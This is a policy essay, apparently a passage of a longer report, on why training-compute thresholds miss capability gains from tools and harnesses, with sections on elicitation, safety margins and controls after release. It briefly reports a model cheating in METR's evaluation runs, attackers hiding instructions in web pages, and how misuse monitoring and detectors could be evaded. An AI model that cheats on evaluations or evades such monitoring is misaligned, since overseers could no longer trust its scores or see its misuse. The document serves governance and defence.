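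But Goemans and colleagues' reply that more people can do serious harm, even if the best systems stay ahead, applies here too. Suppose a certain attack requires the performance of a $10^{26}$ FLOP model without tools. Training one costs about 70 million dollars at the price used earlier. If tools improve performance on that attack as much as 20 times more training compute would, a developer could reach the same level with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or about 3.5 million dollars. The ranking of models hasn't changed, but far more organisations can afford to train one that is good enough. Anyone who can download such a model doesn't have to pay for training.

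### Testing the ranking argument

A single calculation can show when a threshold would survive this. Call a model's gain from tools $g$, measured as a multiple of its training compute $C$. Suppose a regulator wants to examine every system that performs at least as well as a $10^{26}$ model without tools. The system meets that standard if

$$g \times C \geq 10^{26}$$

If $g$ is the same for every model, the regulator only has to divide the threshold by $g$. With a gain of 20, the new threshold would be $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and it would sort models as well as the old one did before tools. In this case, Heim and Koessler's advice to allow for later improvements when setting the threshold works.

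Now suppose that gains range from 1 to 20. A model below $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP can't meet the standard even with the largest gain, and a model at or above $10^{26}$ meets it without any. Between those figures, training compute alone can't settle the question. Here are five models, of which all but the second are invented. The gains are invented too:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from tools | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) | Meets the standard? |
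|---|---|---|---|
| $4 \times 10^{24}$ | 20 | $8 \times 10^{25}$ | No |
| $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ (the running example) | 20 | $1.26 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |
| $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 3 | $6 \times 10^{25}$ | No |
| $5 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.5 | $7.5 \times 10^{25}$ | No |
| $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 1 | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |

A threshold of $10^{26}$ would miss the running example. A threshold of $5 \times 10^{24}$ would catch it, but would also catch two models that don't meet the standard. A threshold of $10^{25}$ would miss the example and still catch those two models.

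The width of this uncertain range depends on how much the gains vary, not on their average. If every gain in the example were ten times larger, the range would move down to between $5 \times 10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP, but its top would still be 20 times its bottom.

It also matters whether larger or smaller models gain more from tools. Suppose the gain rises in proportion to training compute, from 1 at $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to 20 at $10^{26}$. Tools then widen the differences between models, and a training compute threshold of about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would perfectly separate the models that reach the equivalent of $10^{26}$ with tools from those that don't. If the gain instead falls in the same proportion, from 20 to 1, every model in the range ends up equivalent to $10^{26}$, and training compute doesn't predict how well a model performs with tools.

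The actual spread across models is unknown. The figures of 1 and 20 come roughly from Toolformer, where they describe one model on different tasks, but the calculation needs figures for different models on the same task. In the earlier experiments, the same tools often helped one model much more than another, but nobody has converted those differences into training compute. The differences may also exaggerate the problem, because a model that does badly in one harness can do well in another, and a determined attacker would look for the harness that suits the model.

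So a threshold can still separate a $10^{23}$ model from a $10^{26}$ one, but it can't sharply separate models that are within a factor of 20 of each other. Ansari (2026) reviews much of this literature in *Beyond Training* and similarly considers thresholds necessary as a first screen but insufficient for governing what happens after training.

### Lower thresholds

The simplest fix is to set the threshold at the bottom of the uncertain range. With a standard of $10^{26}$ and gains of up to 20 times, the threshold would be $5 \times 10^{24}$, which would cover the running example. The same reasoning would lower the EU's threshold to $5 \times 10^{23}$. Training a model with that much compute costs about 350,000 dollars, which many small firms can afford.

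Lowering the threshold from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP would roughly double the number of models under the rules by the end of 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above $10^{26}$ and 165 above $10^{25}$ by then. The forecast count also grows faster each year, so any fixed threshold would become more expensive to enforce. Heim and Koessler note that falling computing costs are a reason to raise thresholds over time, while better training methods are a reason to lower them.

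The regulatory burden depends on what the threshold triggers. Registering a few hundred models is manageable, but fully evaluating each one and auditing it every year would be much harder. A law could therefore require registration at a low threshold and evaluation at a higher one. MIRI's Technical Governance Team uses several thresholds in a far stricter proposal, an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need approval and runs above $10^{24}$ would be illegal, which would rule out training the running example.

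Legislators could also lower the threshold only for models that raise a particular concern. Executive Order 14110 did this with a threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models that use biological sequence data. This approach suits dangers that arise from the training data, but it is harder to apply to tools, because a general model may become a hacking system only when somebody connects it to a debugger, long after training ends.

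### Adding inference compute to the total

If training compute leaves out what happens during use, an obvious response is to count inference as well. But at about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, a million-token run of the running example adds only $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, and the model's training compute is $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP short of the European threshold. To make up the difference, it would have to process

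$$\frac{3.7 \times 10^{24}}{1.4 \times 10^{11}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens}$$

or about 26 trillion. That is 26 million runs of a million tokens each. After the last of them, the parameters would be the same as before the first, and the model would be no more capable.

The total compute used to run a model would mostly measure its popularity. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the model would cross the threshold in 26 days. With 1,000 such users, an identical copy would take more than 7,000 years, even if one of them was using it to run a cyberattack. For an open-weight model, nobody could add up the total, because copies run on computers all over the world. A regulator that wants to know how widely a model is used can count its users instead, as the EU already does in its criteria for designation.

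Ord gives a more general reason not to count inference compute toward the threshold. Thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but a total that includes inference would depend on how a model is used, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

### A second tier and effective compute

Ord suggests keeping the $10^{26}$ threshold for models in general and adding a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$, for models given extra training to benefit from a lot of inference compute. The lower threshold would cover the running example if its developer had trained it to reason at length. A law could treat training in tool use the same way.

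In early 2025, a second tier would have separated reasoning models from most others. By late 2026, developers routinely train models to reason and call tools, so the second tier would work almost like a general threshold of $10^{24}$. A developer could also release a model without this training and leave others to add it, which can take very little compute, as Toolformer showed. Ord himself says that a second tier would make the rules more complex and the boundaries less clear.

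Another option is effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in efficiency. Heim and Koessler consider it a better indicator of risk than raw training compute but much harder to measure. For tools, the adjusted figure would be $g \times C$, so someone would first have to measure $g$, which changes with the task and the harness. That would require testing how well the system performs, and the regulator could use the test result directly instead of converting it into FLOP. Effective compute also lacks one of the main attractions of training compute, which is that developers can tell before training whether the rules will apply.

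### Closing legal loopholes

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the rules for specific methods that save training compute. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model. They estimate that this and similar methods can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A law could automatically cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower for models trained this way. Another method is to add new parameters to a finished model and continue training, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute. For models trained like this, they suggest European thresholds of $5 \times 10^{24}$ or $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The running example would exceed these lower thresholds if its developer had used either method, but not if somebody had only given it a browser.

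Their proposal for inference applies to each request instead of adding up all use, so popularity wouldn't matter. If a developer uses far more inference compute per request than is standard for a model of that size, the law would credit the model with the training compute that this replaces. In their example, a $10^{24}$ model normally uses about $10^{11}$ FLOP per request. Its developer raises this to $10^{15}$, and the law then treats it as a $10^{26}$ model. (They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

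The baseline is a bigger problem. At two operations per parameter, a compute-optimal model of that size uses somewhat more than $10^{11}$ FLOP per token, so a thousand-token answer would be about three orders of magnitude above the baseline. By their estimates, that increase replaces about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Read literally, the rule would treat the model as a $10^{26}$ model once it wrote a page or two of text. A workable rule would need a baseline that realistically reflects the compute used for an ordinary request. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect the rule to be hard to enforce, because models that start with much less training compute can improve at maths and coding, and hundreds of models exceed $10^{23}$ FLOP.

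Even with a better baseline, the rule would miss some of the largest gains from tools because it detects only unusually heavy inference. In the experiment with long chains of switches, running code greatly improved small models' performance without using many more tokens.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes ways to make the training total harder to manipulate. Developers would count everything they spend on a project, including on teacher models and discarded versions, and submit itemised reports for regulators to audit. Regulators would also update the rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. The reports would matter because no jurisdiction examined in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

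Casper and colleagues define development to include creating scaffolding, so a developer would also count the compute it spends building a harness. That amount is usually tiny compared with training compute, and it doesn't reflect how much the harness helps. They also exempt the compute used to create models that a developer downloads for free, partly because that amount is often impossible to find out. A firm that adds a search engine and a coding environment to the open-weight example model would therefore leave out the original $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and report only the compute it spent on its own development.

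## How can tests before release allow for tools added later?

Before a model's release, testers can only test it with tools that already exist. The usual answer is to test with good tools and a generous budget, then add a safety margin for later improvements. The EU's Code of Practice asks the developers of the most advanced models to do both. However, nobody has a reliable way to choose how large the margin should be. If a later test shows that it was too small, the developer can't take back parameters that people have already downloaded.

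### Elicitation step by step

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the best performance a model can give. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* counts prompts and access to external tools among the many ways to improve a model after training, and calls for tests that uncover the full range of what people could use it for. For a cyberattack, the work could go like this:

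1. The testers choose a threat actor. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe one that could serve: a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to a million euros on one operation. (The Code uses this group to set standards for protecting models from theft.)
2. They give the model the tools and budget that this group could have, such as a browser, a coding environment, ordinary security-testing software and enough tokens for long attempts. They also switch off the model's safeguards, because the group might get around them.
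3. They improve the harness. They read the failed runs, work out whether the model lacked a skill or the harness got in its way, and try again. They do this on practice tasks, since a harness tuned on the final tasks would produce inflated scores.
4. They record how performance grows with tokens, attempts and engineering time. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound.
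5. They add a margin for what they missed and for what other people may add later.

The third step can matter a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. It also reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original study of time horizons, and less on the rest. In three months, the ten professionals in the Code would have about 130 weeks of working time between them, but they would need much of it for the attack itself.

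Testers also make far fewer attempts than an attacker could. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so $100,000 would pay for more than 1,000 runs. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, ten test runs will all fail 95% of the time, but a group that makes 1,000 attempts should expect about five successes. A defended network might stop some of those attempts, but ten failures in a row are still weak evidence that a model is safe.

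### The ceiling and the attacker's budget

Testers could instead look for the best performance anyone could ever get from the model, but they would never know when to stop, because failing to find a better harness doesn't prove that none exists. Goemans and colleagues call this ceiling an increasingly elusive target. They report that developers are turning to the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

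An answer to the narrower question applies only to the chosen actor. A result for a lone criminal with $1,000 is little help in predicting what an intelligence agency could do. The answer also goes out of date as token prices fall and better harnesses spread. If the developer releases the parameters, people could keep improving the system for years, so answering the narrower question again comes close to searching for the ceiling.

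### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers can follow the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter's chairs assumed that there would be 5 to 15 such companies, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also urged the Commission to update the compute threshold or find other ways to limit the duties to the frontier.

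The chapter applies to models rather than systems, but developers who follow it can't ignore tools. Samwald and colleagues ask them to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. Elicitation has to meet at least two standards:

- It must match what the relevant misuse actors could do.
- It must match the model's expected use, for example with an equivalent harness and tools. Expected use includes systems that the developer is planning or considering. It also includes systems that people already build on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use.

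The second standard would cover a browser or a coding environment for almost any current model. It wouldn't cover a private harness unknown to the developer, but the first standard might, if someone seeking to misuse the model could build one.

Under the Code, testers should also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix faults that artificially lower scores. The Code describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. The developer must then tell the Commission's AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

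Finally, when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. The Code gives no number for this margin.

Developers already report some of these practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reports of eight developers with the Code's standards. The practices it lists include flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, giving a model five attempts and counting a success on any of them. These are the developers' own accounts, and a reader can't easily tell whether a company had a better harness that it didn't use.

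### What an outside tester has to take on trust

METR faced this problem in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR also tested the model with OpenAI's Codex harness and measured a time horizon of less than an hour, although on a slightly different set of tasks.

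These checks couldn't rule out a better technique that only OpenAI knew about, so METR sent the company a list of questions. OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance", and that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Even if they were true, OpenAI could have left out several techniques that each helped a little but together produced a large gain.

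METR was also short of time. The evaluation took two weeks, about half of the Code's 20 business days. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, so it collected its main results after that date. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

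Scoring decisions also affected the estimate. METR counted as failures 14 runs in which the model had cheated, and kept seven tasks it had identified as problematic. Making the opposite choice in both cases would have nearly doubled the estimate, to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR judged that this was still far from a worrying level. For a model closer to that level, an uncertainty of this size could change the decision on whether to release it.

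### A safety margin in numbers

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that currently seems dangerous. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it performs as well as a $10^{26}$ FLOP model does with today's tools. If later additions could be worth a factor of 5 in training compute, the safeguards have to start at

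$$\frac{10^{26}}{5} = 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would be below the danger level at release, but additions worth a factor of 5 would make it perform like a $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP model, which is above that level. The 70-billion-parameter example would need no safeguards at a factor of 5, but it would at a factor of 20, because safeguards would then start at $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

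Testers measure capability rather than compute, so they would need to convert the factor into points on a test. Suppose the danger level is a score of 60% on a cyber test, and each doubling of training compute adds 7 points. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 points, so the safeguards would apply from a score of 44%. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 30 points, so they would apply from 30%.

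The margin should cover only what the tests leave out. If the testers gave the model a browser and a coding environment, its score already includes the benefit of both. Counting that benefit again in the margin would put safeguards on models that don't need them.

### How could anyone know the factor?

Estimates by Davidson and colleagues suggest that a margin of 5 could easily be too small, since at least seven of the additions they studied were worth more than 20 on the test where they helped most. But many of those additions are now standard and a good test would already include them, so the margin has to cover only future additions.

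To estimate how much later tools might add to a model, researchers could test a two-year-old model twice, first with the best tools and harness available at its release and then with the best available today. If they did this for many models, they would learn how much a typical model gains in its first two years and how much the most improved one gains. Goemans and colleagues call for research along these lines. The results might still underestimate future gains, because some additions help only once a model is capable enough to use them.

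A factor measured on one model may also be wrong for the next. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested five models in three harnesses on general-assistant tasks. Before collecting any data, its author predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 6 for GPT-5.5. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures cuts the Opus gap to 14 points and the Sonnet gap to 10. Either way, the results don't support the hope that the problem will shrink by itself as models improve.

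Extra inference compute tends to improve performance along a fairly smooth curve, which testers can extend to forecast further gains. Goemans and colleagues think that gains from tools and harnesses are harder to extrapolate, and they don't think developers can rely heavily on forecasts yet.

METR's report contains an example of a cautious forecast, although it concerns OpenAI's future models rather than additions to an existing one. METR extended the trend in time horizons by six months, assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house 60 days earlier, and used a result near the top of the range from its simulations. The forecast for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR considered too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying. METR had several years of data on new models, but a similar forecast for one model after release would need repeated measurements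 of that model as tools improved, and developers rarely publish those.

Until such data exist, the choice of factor depends largely on which mistake seems worse. A larger margin restricts more harmless models but lets fewer models become dangerous after release.

### When to test again

As tools improve, they use up the margin. Developers therefore need to know which events should lead to a new test, and somebody has to notice them:

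| Event | Does the Code list it as a possible reason to reassess? | Who would probably notice first? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a tool or allows more inference compute | Yes | The developer |
| Customers build the model into a new kind of system | Yes | The customers |
| Someone publishes a much better harness | Not by name, but it could count as a better testing method | People who follow agent leaderboards |
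| The price of running the model falls sharply | Only if the developer named it in advance as a condition | Anyone who compares prices |
| Someone uses the model in a serious attack | Yes | The victim or investigators |

Under the Code, a developer must reassess the risks if it has good reason to think such an event has seriously weakened its case that they are acceptable. If it plans to add the tool itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

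A fall in price is easy to overlook because the model and its tools stay the same. If token prices drop by 90%, an attacker with a fixed budget can use ten times as many tokens per attempt, which is 3.3 doublings. In AISI's example of a model that succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens, each doubling adds about 5 percentage points. If that continued, the success rate would rise to about 47%.

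Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, GitHub, research papers and social media for new ways to improve their models. The Code also includes known malware in its examples of what to monitor. Such monitoring should find published harnesses, but it could miss private ones, such as the framework that the group behind the Claude Code espionage campaign built for its own use. A developer that hosts its model can look for the use of private harnesses in its logs, and cloud companies might notice some of it, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what other people do with their copies.

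Developers can't repeat a full evaluation for every new harness. The Code lets them run lighter tests at set trigger points and move to a full evaluation if the results justify it. Suppose a model scored 38% before release on the invented cyber test, where safeguards apply from 44%. Its developer could try each promising new harness on a small set of tasks and start a full evaluation once the score came close to 44%.

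### Released parameters and models below the threshold

If a hosted model turns out to be too dangerous, its developer can remove a tool, lower the token limit, restrict access or withdraw the model. The Code lists withdrawal and recall as possible measures. But once people have downloaded the parameters, a recall can only stop further downloads from the developer's own site. A retest would still be useful for warning possible victims.

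The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover everything people might add for as long as they use it. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by hosting the model first and publishing the parameters later, an option the Code mentions. Suppose the best outside harness raised the model's score from 38% to 41% during a year of hosted use. The developer would then have some evidence about the size of later gains before publishing the parameters, which can't be undone, although the following year could bring a larger jump.

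None of this helps if no one is required to test the model. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, describes a hypothetical cyber agent built on a model below the compute threshold. On its own and with an ordinary budget, the model scores below the danger level. With code execution and web retrieval, it can map a target's weak points, try out attacks and look up newly disclosed software flaws. As a real example of a strong model below the threshold, the poster cites DeepSeek-R1, which took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

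Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget available to users. For a hosted model, the developer sets that limit and can test up to it. For an open-weight model like the running example, each user decides how much to spend, and Caparelli Piochi asks only for disclosure in the model's documentation. A large budget isn't enough without tools, because testers who gave the model 100 million tokens but no way to run code would still miss much of what the imagined agent could do.

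## Which rules could act after a model is released?

After a model's release, regulators could act through the company that developed it, the firms that add tools to it and the cloud companies that run the resulting systems. Most rules that act at this stage depend on a company being able to see what a system is doing and stop it. If somebody runs downloaded parameters on their own hardware, regulators have little left except ordinary law and measures that make society harder to harm.

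### Rules for large companies

A law could regulate the biggest AI developers as organisations, whatever models they release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose this in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the past calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They also consider triggers based on spending on compute alone, or on spending combined with training compute. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.)

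Unlike current American laws, the sample text doesn't require a company to have a model above a compute threshold. The 70-billion-parameter example cost about $4.4 million to train, less than half a percent of a billion-dollar research budget. If a company with a budget that size had built it, the law would cover the company's work on the model, including any tools added later. The law would not apply to a start-up that built the same model.

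Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A drugmaker's actions don't usually make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers also keep changing what they sell, including the software around a model and the amount of inference compute it uses.

A rule about models has to define when a model counts as new. A rule about companies could instead require them to report any major new capabilities at regular intervals, and to file an extra report whenever they make a decision that is likely to increase capabilities substantially. One of the paper's examples is integrating an existing model into a new system. Adding a powerful new tool could therefore lead to a report without anyone having to decide whether the model itself had changed.

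The company is also the right unit for risks that come from combining models. Suppose a developer has a highly skilled agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology, and a much weaker model trained on data about it. Testing each model alone might reveal little risk, but the two together could be dangerous.

The regulator would need to see the company's accounts and would otherwise rely mostly on its reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit to particular duties, which could range from disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants. The costs would fall on few companies, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A firm might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but banking regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one.

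Goemans and colleagues warn that licences and entry requirements can protect incumbents from competition, and that internal risk procedures can turn into box-ticking. A trigger of $1 billion largely avoids protecting incumbents because it places no duties on start-ups. The concern about competition would be much stronger for a licence that every developer needed.

But exempting small firms also leaves their models unregulated, and open-weight models spread beyond any firm's control. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for companies would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many models behind the frontier, and say they don't have "any very good answer" for that case. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without intensive international coordination.

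### Duties on firms that add tools

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model by fine-tuning it or building scaffolding around it. This would include the firm that turned the example model into a research assistant, but not a firm that used the model unchanged.

There are good reasons to give such a firm its own duties. It knows its harness, its customers and the private data it has connected, whereas the original developer can't predict every modification. A modification can also undo safety work that the law required of the original developer. This can happen by accident, because fine-tuning a model even on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. If a law regulates only the original developer, the regulator may be unable to step in directly when that developer's precautions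 fail, and the developer may forbid useful modifications to protect itself.

The main argument against direct duties is that they would cover so many firms. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. One official spending a working day on each would need about 80 years to review them all. Many downstream developers are small, so compliance would cost them proportionally more. They may also know too little about how a model was trained to find its risks, especially if they access it only through another company's servers.

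Williams and colleagues also found that verified cases of harm caused by downstream developers were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it's hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. They wrote this in March 2025, before Anthropic reported the espionage campaign that used Claude Code.

One proposal is to start with voluntary guidance for everyone and require original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. Under this proposal, governments would add targeted duties for downstream developers only where those firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These might include testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

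This order suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. A company that hosts a model can limit how customers modify it. The developer of the example model has published the parameters, so it cannot control which tools other firms connect to the model. The case for targeted downstream duties therefore arises much sooner for open-weight models.

### Finding the few systems that matter

Most systems built on a model don't need special rules. Goemans and colleagues give language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer-service agents as examples of products that mostly add little to what the best AI can do. They would focus on systems that are significantly more capable than their base model, particularly in coding, AI research and cybersecurity. They admit that these systems are hard to find among so many providers.

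A regulator could narrow the search in steps:

1. Select systems by purpose, such as products that look for security flaws or write software without supervision.
2. Check leaderboards and companies' own claims for unusually strong results.
3. Test the remaining systems, and test each base model in a standard harness for comparison.

In the experiments described earlier, most harness changes moved a score by less than 10 points, so only a few systems should stand out at the third step.

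Comparing a system with its base model shows how much a firm has added, but the firm's duties should depend on what the finished system can do. On the invented cyber test from the previous section, a score of 60% or more is dangerous. A firm that raises a model's score from 20% to 45% has added far more than one that raises it from 58% to 61%, yet only the second firm's system is dangerous. The original developer could help both firms by publishing which tools and harness it used in its own tests, so that they know what those tests didn't cover.

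These steps would find products that companies advertise, but would probably miss private ones.

### Limits on access

A company that hosts a model can decide which customers may use its most dangerous abilities. It knows each customer's account and payment details, and it can usually see the requests. In September 2026, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

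A cloud company can set its own conditions for using another developer's model. Ansari describes how Google does this for some of Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos. Customers must agree to extra terms before using these models on Google's cloud. Google also keeps their prompts and the models' responses for 60 days, regardless of how long Anthropic would keep them.

Withholding a tool has limited effect because a model requests tools by writing text. A customer can connect their own debugger to a hosted model even if the host doesn't offer one. To prevent dangerous use, the host has to control what the model writes, either by training it to refuse or by filtering its output.

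Companies' filters work in very different ways. Amazon sells one that customers configure. OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers have to call from their own software, and Google lets customers adjust how strictly it blocks several kinds of content. Anthropic applies its rules on its own servers. A law that required "an output filter" would mean something different at each company. A firm that wanted to build a harmful system could leave an optional filter switched off, although these companies also monitor for abuse in other ways.

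Limits on tokens per minute mainly slow an attacker down. In the documentation that Ansari collected in May 2026, Anthropic's limits ranged from 30,000 input tokens per minute for new customers to 10 million for established ones. An attempt at a simulated network attack can use 100 million tokens. If these are nearly all input, the attempt would take 2.3 days at the lower limit and 10 minutes at the higher one. OpenAI raises a customer's limits according to how much they have paid, with the top level starting at $1,000. Paying this much may show that a customer is a serious business, but it is weak evidence of their intentions.

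Restricting access mostly burdens legitimate users. A hospital's security team may need the same abilities as an attacker to test its own network, and a small hospital may struggle to get approval. Attackers can lie about their purpose or steal an approved account. Access limits on one company's service do little to restrict an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters and run them elsewhere.

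### Permissions, logs and identifiers

The harness runs every tool, so it can check each request before acting on it. In the research assistant built on the example model, the harness could let the model read public web pages and run code in an isolated workspace. It could require a person's approval for every email and block any request to delete customer records.

All four cloud and AI companies that Ansari examined offer ways to define such permissions. OpenAI also supplies a ready-made isolated workspace for agents, while the other three mostly give customers guidance on building their own. These controls protect a firm from its agent's mistakes and from attackers who hide instructions in a web page. They don't help if the firm itself is the attacker, because the firm sets the controls.

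Logs can help investigators after something has gone wrong. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange to have none of their content kept. Google's standard period is 90 days. If a company discovered a break-in after six weeks, OpenAI's routine logs from the first day would probably be gone. Keeping logs longer would help investigators but would also create a larger store of private conversations that someone could steal or misuse.

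Goemans and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, which it could present to every website it visits. If the agent caused damage, the website's owner could report the identifier to the company that issued it, and the company would know which customer was responsible. Identifiers could also help investigators work out what happened in interactions between agents from several firms, which tests of a single model can't predict.

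A malicious operator would leave the identifier out, so the scheme helps against deliberate attacks only if websites block or restrict agents without one. Websites can't always tell an agent from a person, so such restrictions would probably inconvenience many ordinary visitors too.

No current feature does quite the same job. Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs some tool requests, so they can detect tampering when a customer sends the material back. But someone who finds an agent in their network can't use these signatures to learn who sent it.

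### What can a cloud company see?

A cloud company that hosts a model receives the customer's text and can inspect it. A company that only rents out chips knows who the customer is and how much computing they use, but it normally can't see the model's inputs or outputs.

Checking customers' identities is the simplest form of oversight. Banks do this under rules against money laundering, which Ansari considers the closest comparison. Those rules took more than thirty years to develop and now apply in over 200 jurisdictions. They depend on cooperation between regulators in different countries, because criminals move money to wherever the checks are weakest, and AI users could move their work in the same way. Goemans and colleagues note that critics consider identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy.

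A second option is to look for unusual amounts of computing. This works much better for training than for use. Training the example model would occupy 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips for about ten weeks. A cyberattack that used 100 million tokens would take

$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}}{5 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP per second}} = 28{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about eight hours on a single chip. That assumes the chip runs as efficiently as in training. In practice it would probably take several times longer, but a customer who rents one chip for a day or two won't attract attention. Even 1,000 such attacks would occupy only eight chips for about six weeks at the same efficiency.

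Reading the content of requests would reveal far more, but it raises a serious privacy problem. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it's unclear whether laws such as the EU's data protection rules would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful. As a compromise, Goemans and colleagues suggest that an automated system keep and open particular logs only when a very accurate detector flags a specific kind of misuse. They question whether even this would be legal and affordable at the necessary scale.

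The detector would have to be very accurate because attackers are rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are planning attacks. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand other customers would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Now suppose the company opens a flagged customer's logs only if their computing use has also jumped, which is true of nine in ten attackers and one in a hundred other customers. It would then open the logs of about eight attackers and ten innocent customers.

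Goemans and colleagues recommend combining signals for this reason, but the calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the two signals are unrelated among innocent customers. A security firm testing its clients' networks would often trigger both, so the cloud company would also need to know which customers had a legitimate reason for such work. An attacker could still divide the work among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole pattern.

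### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 preprint, *Beyond Training*, is a broad attempt to assess controls on AI models in use. It defines twenty mechanisms, of which six monitor what a system does, seven help verify that the information is true, and seven limit what the system can do. Ansari searched the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon for each mechanism and rated how ready it was:

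| Rating | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Rate limits |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 | Secure hardware that proves which model it ran |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
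| Speculative | No commercial version exists | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

The fifteen are less ready for regulators to rely on than their label suggests, because the label means only that companies already use the technology, perhaps for billing. For example, several companies publish the results of tests on their models, but an outsider has no technical way to confirm that the company ran the test as described.

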